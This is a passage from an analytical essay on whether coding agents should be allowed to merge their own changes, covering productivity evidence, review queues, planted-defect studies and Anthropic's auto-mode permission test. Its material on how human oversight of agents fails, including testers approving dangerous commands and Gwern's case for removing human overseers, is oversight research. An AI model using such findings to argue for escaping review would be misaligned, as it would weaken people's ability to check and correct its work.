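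The new lines of code are probably less useful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's central figure, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4 times and the gain in the formula to about 2.1 times. Agents also make it easy to write things nobody would have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

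In that trial, Becker and colleagues also found that developers wrote 47 per cent more code, relative to the forecast size of the task, when they could use AI. The tools were slowing the developers down, so a manager who measured productivity by lines of code would have wrongly reported a large gain.

The share of code that AI writes has a similar weakness as a measure of productivity. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued in late 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers' productivity would probably less than double, because easily produced code of little value increases the share much more than it increases useful output.

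Measures closer to the finished product show smaller gains. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) summarises a working paper by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which autonomous agents produced 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more software releases. Hyrax blames the gap on review, which may well contribute, but the gap would also appear if the extra code were worth little or if testing and planning had not kept up.

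METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This pace differs from an engineer's productivity because better models also require computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

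Counting pull requests avoids rewarding wordy code, but pull requests have no fixed size. In *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) makes the same criticism of counting features, bugs or story points (scores teams give tasks to indicate their size).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use auto mode in place of most permission prompts "ship about 25% more PRs". Anthropic gives no confidence interval and does not describe any random assignment. If people who switched on auto mode were already opening ten pull requests a week while others opened eight, the difference would be 25 per cent even if auto mode had no effect.

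Some of the gain may be real, since an agent that doesn't stop for permission can work for longer. But that gain would come from removing permission prompts, and some of these customers still have a person decide what to merge. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, for example, agents run in auto mode and engineers then review the finished pull requests.

### A trial of the right to merge

None of these studies varies the agent's right to commit or merge. They compare other things:

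| Study | What differed | How it came to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, and METR's follow-up | Permission to use AI | At random, by task |
| Cui and colleagues | Access to Copilot | At random |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | Claude model | At random, by person |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Use of a command-line agent | Engineers' choice |
| Chen and Stratton | Adoption of coding agents | Firms' choice |
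| Hua | Claude model | Government order |
| Anthropic's auto mode figure | Permission prompts or automatic screening | Customers' choice |

To isolate the merge right, a trial would have to keep the model, the permission prompts and the automated checks the same for every change. Once a change had passed the checks, a computer would assign it at random to one of three treatments:

- **Approve first:** a person reads the change and must approve it before it is merged.
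- **Read afterwards:** the agent merges at once, and a person reads the change within a day and can revert it.
- **Checks only:** the agent merges at once, and nobody has to read the change.

A person reads the change under both "approve first" and "read afterwards", so the difference between them is the effect of making the merge wait. This effect includes the time saved by merging first and any harm a fault does before someone reads the code. Comparing "read afterwards" with "checks only" shows how many hours the reading takes and what it catches. A simpler trial of approval against no approval would not separate these effects.

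The team should write down each task before the draw, so that nobody can hold back awkward ones, as METR's developers did. It should assign the treatment only after the checks have passed, so that neither the developer nor the agent can tailor the change to it. For safety, the trial should leave out changes to payments, passwords and anything else that a revert cannot fix. Its results would then apply only to the changes it included.

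The main outcomes would be the number of tasks finished, the time from request to production, the hours everyone spent, including reviewers, and the harm from faults over the following months. The number of pull requests would be a poor measure, since an agent that can merge freely might split its work into smaller ones. Examiners who do not know which group a change came from should also inspect a sample from each. Otherwise "checks only" could look safe merely because nobody looked for faults.

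The trial would need to be large, because most changes are sound. If the share of changes with a fault is *p*₁ under one treatment and *p*₂ under another, the number of changes needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

In the AIDev pull requests, 4.5 per cent of agents' merged changes needed a specific repair within 30 days. A comparison of two groups would need about 3,500 changes in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 6 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a doubling to 9 per cent by the same standard would take about 480 per group. A busy company could manage either. But if one change in 10,000 caused a serious outage, detecting a doubling of that risk would take about 235,000 changes per group, so a company would have to rely on other evidence for rare disasters.

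Assigning individual changes to treatments would also understate how much waiting for approval slows work. If two-thirds of the changes skip the wait, reviewers have a smaller backlog and approve the remaining third sooner than they normally would. The trial would also miss any change in what developers ask for, since they may give the agent more to do if they know its finished work will be committed without waiting. Assigning whole teams to one treatment for several months would capture both effects, but it would require a great many teams because repositories differ so much in how they handle agents' work.

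## What is lost when every change waits for a person

A human merge step delays finished changes and takes up reviewers' time. It may also leave agents' parallel work waiting or in conflict, discourage repairs too small to justify a review, and slow urgent fixes. It may also keep an agent from observing how its code behaves in production. How much a team loses depends mainly on how busy its reviewers are. If they have time to spare, the losses may be hard to notice, but if agents write more than the reviewers can read, the whole team can work only as fast as the reviewers do.

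### What an agent can do before anyone approves

One loss that people associate with suggest-only arrangements arises only when the agent cannot run code. An assistant that just completes lines in an editor never sees an error message, so the developer has to run the code, notice the crash, and report the details back. An agent on a side branch can run the code and see the errors itself, as it did with the delivery fix, before a reviewer is involved.

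*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, a Meta agent that handles routine work such as removing unused code. RACER writes each change in a sandbox (an isolated environment), checks it, and tries again if the build or the tests fail. At the time of the study, about 3,000 of its changes entered Meta's code each week, 59 per cent of them without any human revision.

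Even the freedom to run code may add little for small bugs. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compares three agents under rules that range from a ban on running code to no limit. On SWE-bench Lite, Codex fixed 74 per cent of the bugs under the ban and 73 per cent without a limit. Running code did not reliably help with the bugs in the study, but each of them came with a written description. An agent probably gains more from running code when nobody knows the cause of a fault, or when a change spans a dozen files.

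| Loss | Permission that would avoid it |
|---|---|
| Proposing code without having tried it | Running code on a side branch |
| Delay, reviewers' hours, longer exposure to conflicts, small repairs that nobody reviews | Merging |
| Slow urgent fixes, no experiments on live traffic | Merging and deploying |

Permission to merge saves the reviewers' hours only if nobody reads the change afterwards.

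### Why faster writing can lengthen the wait

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only one part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times as fast. Suppose a change takes two days, one for writing and one for review, including the wait. An agent that writes ten times as fast cuts the total to 1.1 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. An agent that writes instantly cuts it to one day, exactly twice as fast, and no better agent can reduce it further.

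This calculation assumes that review starts only after the change is written and takes as long as it did before. The limit it gives applies only to how soon a single change can arrive. The agent can write other changes while the first one waits, so the team may finish far more than twice as many changes, provided the reviewers can keep up.

A simple queue shows what happens as they fall behind. Let λ be the average number of changes that arrive per day and μ the average number that one reviewer can handle. The mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

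*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and eight arrive, each change takes an average of half a day to clear review, of which only a tenth of a day is reading and the rest is waiting. At 9.5 arrivals a day the average rises to two days, so 19 per cent more work quadruples the time per change. At 12 there is no stable average, because the queue keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, calculates the next backlog as the current one plus new work minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. With 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by an average of two changes a day, so after 20 working days the reviewer is 40 changes behind.

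The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at random times and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer who works steadily and a queue that has had time to settle. Real reviewers go to meetings and agents often deliver work in batches, and both make the wait longer. If every review took the same time, the average wait before a review starts would halve. A second reviewer sharing the queue would help even more. If each reviewer could handle ten changes a day and 12 arrived daily, the mean time from arrival to the end of review would be about 0.16 days.

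Coding agents can increase a team's output and still make each change take longer to deliver if a person has to review it. Suppose writing a change takes half a day, review takes another half, and eight changes arrive daily. If agents then make writing instantaneous and developers respond by proposing 9.5 changes a day, the team finishes 19 per cent more work. But each change now takes two days instead of one, all of it in review.

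### How long changes wait in practice

The wait looks short in public GitHub records. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that developers merged 28.3 per cent of 33,707 agent pull requests within a minute. Few of those merges can have involved a reviewer seeing the code for the first time. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that opened the pull request also merged it in 77.5 per cent of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6 per cent of merged human ones.

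The wait is longer when somebody responds. Russo found that agent pull requests with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge, although some of those responses came from bots. Waits also vary widely between projects. For waits of several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average took about 2.8 times as long as usual with agents' pull requests and 2.2 times as long with people's.

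Merge times are hard to compare between agents and people because a developer may merge their own agent's work at once, without waiting for a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds them faster, but by a negligible margin. Neither result shows how long an independent reviewer would take. Measuring from when a pull request is opened can also mislead because, as *Who Approved This?* (2026) points out, it may be open long before it is ready for review.

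The best evidence on how long changes wait for a person inside a company comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among pull requests on which a person had written a review comment, the time within which 90 per cent were finished rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

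Over all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more changes were skipping the wait for human comments and not because reviewers had become faster. The share of merged pull requests with a written human comment had dropped from a peak of about 48 per cent to 21 per cent. Some of the remaining delay may be due to selection, if the changes that still drew comments were the difficult ones.

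In the same study, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues attribute this to fixed reviewer capacity, but that can only be part of the explanation, since a shared backlog should delay both kinds of pull request. Reviewers may also have given AI-written code a lower priority or found it harder to judge. They wrote about 9 per cent more comments on it but did not ask for more rounds of revision.

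### The reviewers' hours

At that firm, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The increase at Meta was similar. Adams and colleagues report that each developer produced 51 per cent more changes a month than a year earlier, and that each change had 106 per cent more lines of significant code. If both averages describe the same changes, reviewers had about three times as many lines to read per developer. They were getting to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

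Clinton describes the same problem at Anthropic. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review. Anthropic automated much of the reviewing and reserved human review for regulated or critical code.

Survey evidence suggests that the problem is common but not universal. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 38 per cent said review cycles had become slower since the adoption of AI tools, 25 per cent said they had become faster. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an obvious interest in showing that review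 capacity is short.

Older data support this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, and their average pull request was much larger. Their review time rose by 91 per cent.

Reviewers waste some of this time on changes that are later abandoned. Dao, Pham and colleagues counted a pull request as abandoned if a person had given feedback, no new commit followed for more than 14 days, and a maintainer rejected it. Of the 2,364 pull requests with human feedback they examined, 3.8 per cent were abandoned. The rate was 10.0 per cent for Codex and 0.9 per cent for Devin. Dao and colleagues write that agents frequently fail when they have to refine their work, which is a much stronger claim than a rate of 3.8 per cent supports. The agent is also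 not necessarily at fault in every case, since a developer may not have passed the feedback on.

The reviews that take the most effort are fairly easy to predict. The same researchers trained a model to predict which pull requests would attract the most reviews and comments, using little more than their size and the types of file they touched. The 20 per cent of pull requests that it ranked highest included 69 per cent of the most demanding ones. A team could use such a ranking to choose which changes to ask an agent to split before review. Comments are an imperfect measure of effort, though, because a reviewer can spend an hour reading and write nothing.

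### Changes that collide while they wait

Because an idle agent draws no salary, waiting for review is mainly a problem when other work depends on the change. A second agent can build on the first one's unmerged branch, but if the reviewer then asks for a different design, both agents have to redo their work.

Waiting also gives changes more time to conflict. In the queue above, when eight changes arrive a day, an average of four others are already open when a new one arrives. At 9.5 a day, the average is 19. If any two open changes have a 2 per cent chance of conflicting, a new change has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one conflict when four others are open, and a 32 per cent chance when 19 are.

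Conflicts are common in public repositories. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 agent pull requests and found textual conflicts in 27.67 per cent. The dataset has no human pull requests for comparison, and the figure doesn't show how many conflicts a faster merge would have avoided. Still, agents overlap often enough for waiting to matter. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which 79.4 per cent of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same repository.

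Two changes can conflict even when their text merges cleanly. One agent may rename a function while another writes new code that calls it by the old name. Both branches pass their tests, but the merged code breaks. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) constructed cases of this problem using 12 helper functions from Django, a web framework, and 97 per cent of the cases failed when the changes were combined. When an agent was told exactly what the other had changed, it repaired 82 per cent of the failures. Real histories of reviewed pull requests rarely contained such failures, so the 97 per cent shows only that they can happen.

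If agents could merge their own changes, fewer changes would conflict, because an agent would more often start from code that already includes the previous agent's work. Some conflicts would remain, since two agents can still start at the same time. A team can also reduce conflicts while keeping human approval, by rerunning the tests on the combined code just before each merge.

### Repairs that are too small to review

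A repair is worth making if its benefit outweighs the effort of writing and reviewing it. Agents can write repairs with very little effort, so review is now the main reason not to make one. Suppose a confusing label on an internal page will waste ten minutes of staff time before the page is retired, and a review takes 15 minutes, including the interruption. Under a suggest-only rule, that repair isn't worth requesting. Two hundred repairs like it would save staff 33 hours but take 50 hours to review.

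Nobody has a good count of these missing repairs, because work that people never request leaves no pull request. The evidence that small repairs compete with larger ones for reviewers' attention is better. Adams and colleagues worry that low-risk changes at Meta take attention away from riskier ones. Spending five minutes reviewing each RACER change that needs no revision would take nearly 150 hours a week.

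Small repairs can still get done when a person has to approve them, however. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes the process used by the two founders of Vycari, a software firm. Overnight, an agent picks the oldest issue that is ready, writes a fix, tests it, opens a pull request and works through an AI reviewer's comments. In the morning, a founder decides whether to ship it. The issues meant for this agent are simple enough for a cheap model to fix without asking questions, so the founders have little left to do except judge the result.

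Batching also helps. If the agent put all 200 label corrections into one pull request, a person could read them in an hour or two. But one bad correction could hold up the other 199.

### Urgent fixes and lessons from production

A change that fixes a live fault can go to the front of the queue, so its delay depends on how quickly the team can reach a reviewer. Suppose the delivery bug starts overcharging 30 customers an hour at two in the morning, and an agent has a fix within minutes. If the first reviewer arrives at eight, about 180 customers will need refunds. If an on-call engineer approves the fix within 15 minutes, about eight will. An on-call rota therefore avoids most of the loss, but it means waking an engineer.

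Anthropic accepts this delay. Its incident agent can read production logs and sometimes write a fix, but the fix has to go through a separate agent and a human reviewer. The arrangement also shows that an agent can learn from production without permission to change it. After a person merges and deploys the code, the agent can check the logs for errors as well as if it had deployed the code itself.

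The agent loses the ability to experiment freely. Suppose it has six ideas for making the checkout page faster and can find out which works only by testing them on real traffic. If it tries them in turn and each approval takes half a day, approvals alone take three days. A person could instead approve the whole experiment at the start, with a limit of 1 per cent of customers and an automatic stop if errors rise, so that the agent would wait only once.

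### Does an agent need merge rights to beat an adviser?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes the general case against restricting AI to advice. The essay responds to the idea of a "tool AI", which works out what to do and leaves people to do it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued that most software can find the best action and then either display it or carry it out. On that view, an organisation can give up only the execution and keep nearly all of the intelligence.

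Gwern disagrees for two reasons. The first is economic and relies on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, the system can never become more than twice as fast while that person stays, and competitors will remove theirs. The better the AI gets, the greater the gain from removing the person. The second reason is that acting makes a system smarter, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to keep working on a hard case. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool.

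Even without merge rights, a coding agent gets most of the gain in intelligence that comes from choosing its own actions. On a side branch, it can choose which files to read, which designs to try and when to stop. It lacks only the ability to experiment on live systems. Gwern's point about choosing not to act matters less here because it depends on the agent being able to learn when to hold back, and an agent that could reliably tell its faulty changes from its sound ones would hardly need a reviewer.

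The economic argument does depend on merge rights, but delay matters less for code than for trading. A trading opportunity may vanish in microseconds, whereas most code changes are worth about the same a few hours later. Suppose a change used to take five hours to write and test and another five to get through review, including 20 minutes for the reviewer to read it. If an agent on a side branch cuts writing and testing to half an hour, the change arrives after five and a half hours instead of ten. With merge rights, it would arrive after half an hour.

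That is a big difference for one change, but it may not affect how much work gets finished. If the team has eight tasks a day worth doing, a reviewer can read all eight changes in under three hours, so letting the agent merge wouldn't increase output. If it has 50, a reviewer who does nothing else for eight hours can read only 24, so letting the agent merge would roughly double output, provided the unread changes were sound.

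Companies in the second position seem to behave as Gwern predicts. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent as the volume rose. A target of doubling the number of pull requests added to the pressure, so better agents were not the only cause.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimates that an OpenAI team built a product in about a tenth of the usual time with Codex writing every line, including the tests, the documentation and the configuration of the automated checks. The estimate does not separate the effect of any one permission, so it doesn't show how much merge rights contributed to the gain in speed.

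Gwern also predicts that human overseers will eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for tactical errors. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people helped win games by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, the human partners' mistakes increasingly gave opponents a chance to win. A chess player who overrules a better program can lose the game, but a code reviewer who wrongly rejects a sound change usually only delays the team. Review is therefore worthwhile if it catches enough serious faults to make up for the lost time.

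## How much scrutiny a human reviewer adds

A human merge step stops a faulty change only if the reviewer reads the change closely and also recognises the fault. Suppose reviewers read half of the faulty changes closely and find the fault in 40 per cent of those. If skimming finds nothing, they stop 20 per cent of the faulty changes. In general, if *r* is the share of faulty changes that reviewers read closely and *h* is the share of those in which they find the fault, the detection rate is:

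*d* = *r* × *h*

Researchers can measure *h* by planting faults and counting how many people find them. Estimating *r* is harder, because an approval without comments may follow an hour of reading or none.

### What people find when they look

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether 36 people would catch faults planted in a coding agent's work. Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's functions were correct. Two had an obvious defect that made the automated checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning that they passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

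Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. They rarely failed for lack of trying, since they did some checking of their own in all but six tasks. Most of the failures came later:

| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
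| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The biggest drop is between the number of participants who checked anything and the number who checked something relevant. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the mistake. To find it by testing, a participant had to think of refunds. For example, a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it because the total should be zero.

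Participants who missed a defect were usually sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a change is fine. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

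Programming skill seemed to help, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Senior engineers in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) likewise considered reviews efficient only if the reviewer was at least as senior as the author.

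The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Workplace reviewers could do better, since one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, or worse, since a change that spans a dozen files is far harder to check than a single function with written requirements. The participants had also requested the code themselves, which makes them more like developers checking their own agent's work than colleagues reviewing a pull request. METR's maintainers, who knew their projects well, rejected many changes that had passed every test, but METR did not plant faults, so it could not count how many the maintainers missed.

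Reviewers may not treat code differently when they know that AI helped to write it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), 447 Microsoft engineers carried out 1,788 reviews and rated the code's quality, readability and security. The author's supposed seniority biased the reviews, but disclosure of AI use did not. The finding comes from a company where AI use is routine, and the ratings do not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

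Voss argues in *The Merge Is the Signature* that reviewers should read generated code differently from human-written code. A person's mistakes leave clues, such as a vaguely named variable where the author was unsure what it held. Generated code is equally fluent where it is right and where it is wrong, so a reviewer will find no signs of hesitation. This is plausible, but Voss offers no measurements, and Dissanayake and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison.

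Older research on human-written code suggests that review prevents faults. Doğan reports that McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects and found that commits with little review participation were more likely to have defects after release. Thompson and Wagner studied 3,126 GitHub projects and found that those with high review coverage and participation had fewer later issues and security bugs. Neither study planted faults in the code, so neither shows what share of faults reviewers catch. Projects that review everything may also test more, which could explain part of the difference.

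### How the size of a change affects review

A reviewer with 15 minutes has 18 seconds per line for a 50-line change but less than a second per line for a 1,000-line one. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), which examines stalled open-source contributions, recommends small, focused pull requests, citing earlier research that found them easier to review and potentially quicker to merge. According to research summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, reviewers' success in finding defects also depends on how widely a change is spread and how the author presents it.

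Splitting a large change makes its faults easier to find but does not remove them, because small changes can still contain serious faults. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's automated reviewer, a team of agents that looks for bugs in each pull request. The reviewer reported an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those of fewer than 50. That is less than 7.5 issues per thousand lines for the large changes and more than 10 per thousand for the small ones.

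One of the small changes altered a single line in a production service and looked routine. A team that approves short diffs without close review would have merged it, and it would have broken authentication, which is how the service checks who is using it. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said they would not have caught it alone.

### Design and shared understanding

*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* cites 2015 data from Microsoft in which only about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. The figure does not measure the share of defects that reviewers caught, because it leaves out the defects they missed. Automated tools can now make many of the other comments, such as those on formatting and coding conventions, but judgements about design are harder to automate.

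In *party of one for code review*, the software engineer Kent Beck writes that when he works alone with an AI, he uses review to check whether a change does what he intended and whether the code is still easy to alter. The second check matters even if every test passes. Suppose a shop's rule about free delivery appears in 11 places in the code and an agent corrects all 11. A good reviewer might ask for one shared rule instead, so that nobody has to find all 11 places again when the threshold changes.

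This kind of judgement depends on knowing the project. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) analysed 1,539 reviews that discussed code smells (signs of poor design) in four large open-source projects. It concluded that developers trust reviewers to find these problems mainly because reviewers know the code's context. An agent can read the whole repository, but it may not know that the shop plans to drop the invoicing system next month.

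According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Claude handles style, tests and many bugs in code review, while domain experts still check security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system decides which requests or data to trust.

Review can also spread knowledge of the code. Caulo, Scanniello and colleagues note that developers in surveys and interviews name knowledge transfer as one of the main goals of review, though researchers had not measured its effectiveness from project records. At least two people understand a change when one writes it and another reads it, but nobody does if an agent writes it and a person approves it unread. One participant in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment knew what the code should produce but did not fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12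 regular AI users, another person said their coding skills were getting rusty.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code team started a debate about how much shared understanding of its code a team needs. Wang, Osmani and Lunt (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, write that review has two purposes, finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also said that nobody keeps or needs a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase.

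In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the commentator claudenews (2026) accepts that many teams get by with partial understanding but considers "nobody needs more" a much stronger claim. On claudenews's reading, Anthropic wants engineers to ask Claude to explain whichever part they need at the time. If Claude writes both the code and the explanation, the team needs some way to notice when the explanation is wrong.

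Anthropic is right that a complete model is too much to ask. Few people could hold a large program in their head even before agents, and a team can manage if someone understands each part. The objection becomes serious when nobody on the team has read a part closely. Suppose payments fail at night and the agent reports that the bank's server is at fault. An on-call engineer who doesn't know how the payment code works would find it hard to judge whether that is true. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants produced evidence of a defect in 35 tasks but failed to recognise it in five. This suggests that reviewers who ask for evidence still need to understand it.

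Wang and colleagues report that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. This is good evidence against an immediate collapse in quality, but four months is too short to show whether engineers are losing the ability to repair the code without Claude.

Requiring a human to merge changes preserves a team's understanding of its code only if people read the changes, and a reviewer who checks one threshold learns little about the rest of the codebase. A team that mainly wants to spread knowledge could instead ask engineers to read and explain a few important changes each week, without delaying every merge.

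### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how carefully people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

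The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that screens the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other let through, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
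| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person working alongside the classifier would have added little. The testers stopped six (5 per cent) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably difficult for people as well.

The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say that the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared, and the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

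Claude Code's ordinary usage data also suggest that people approve prompts with little scrutiny. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. The figure also leaves out commands that run without a prompt. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

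By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People are evidently willing to disagree with an agent when it presents a plan, which, unlike a single command, gives them something substantial to form an opinion about. Many of these rejections may concern taste or missing detail, so they do not show that users would notice a dangerous step.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which people approved each action, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode, and someone working on a production database may leave approval prompts on because the work is risky. It also relies on grading by another AI model.

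The experiment has several limits. Anthropic makes auto mode and had a commercial reason to show that it works. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The 89 per cent therefore does not show how much useful work auto mode would interrupt.

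Even allowing for these limits, 13.6 per cent doesn't look like careful oversight, but the figure applies to prompts, not merges. At a merge, the reviewer has at least opened the change to judge it. Still, a reviewer who has to approve 50 agent-written changes in an afternoon may behave much like the testers.

### How closely reviewers read pull requests

Reviewers often approved pull requests without comment even before agents opened many of them. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024; LGTM means "looks good to me") studied five large software projects and found that 64.7 per cent of pull requests had reviews without comments. The researchers examined some of the reviews by hand and found signs of superficial reading 3.5 times as often in those without comments as in those with them.

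Even with that ratio, most comment-free reviews could still have been careful. If 10 per cent of commented reviews were superficial, 35 per cent of comment-free ones would be. The study also found no significant difference between the two groups in how often developers reopened the issues the changes were meant to fix. Pull requests with comment-free reviews did receive more commits after approval, so the merged code sometimes differed from what the reviewer had approved.

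Review comments can be nearly as uninformative as silence. In undated figures from Graphite's *prs merged after minimal review*, reviewers had directly approved 36 per cent of merged pull requests with some text. In more than half of those, the review text totalled fewer than three words, and "LGTM" was among the most common responses.

Voss points out that a quick approval can be sensible. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's small tidy-up has more time for risky changes, and a routine software update that has passed its tests may be safer to merge than to leave waiting for six weeks. But neither point justifies quick approval if reviewers also skim the risky changes.

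The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after the company introduced its automated reviewer. Anthropic introduced it because developers were overstretched and skimmed many pull requests. Before then, reviewers may have read many of the other 84 per cent and found nothing that needed comment. But engineers marked less than 1 per cent of the automated findings as incorrect, which suggests that reviewers had been missing things worth mentioning. That low rate is weak evidence of the findings' value, since an engineer can ignore a useless comment without marking it wrong.

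A change that has passed automated review may still have serious faults. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) had a second AI model review 51 changes that Claude had already approved, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. The changes came from one developer's logs and may have included those that worried paddo most, so the rate elsewhere could be much lower. The result also does not show that a human reviewer would have found the bugs.

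### Why counts of unreviewed agent changes disagree

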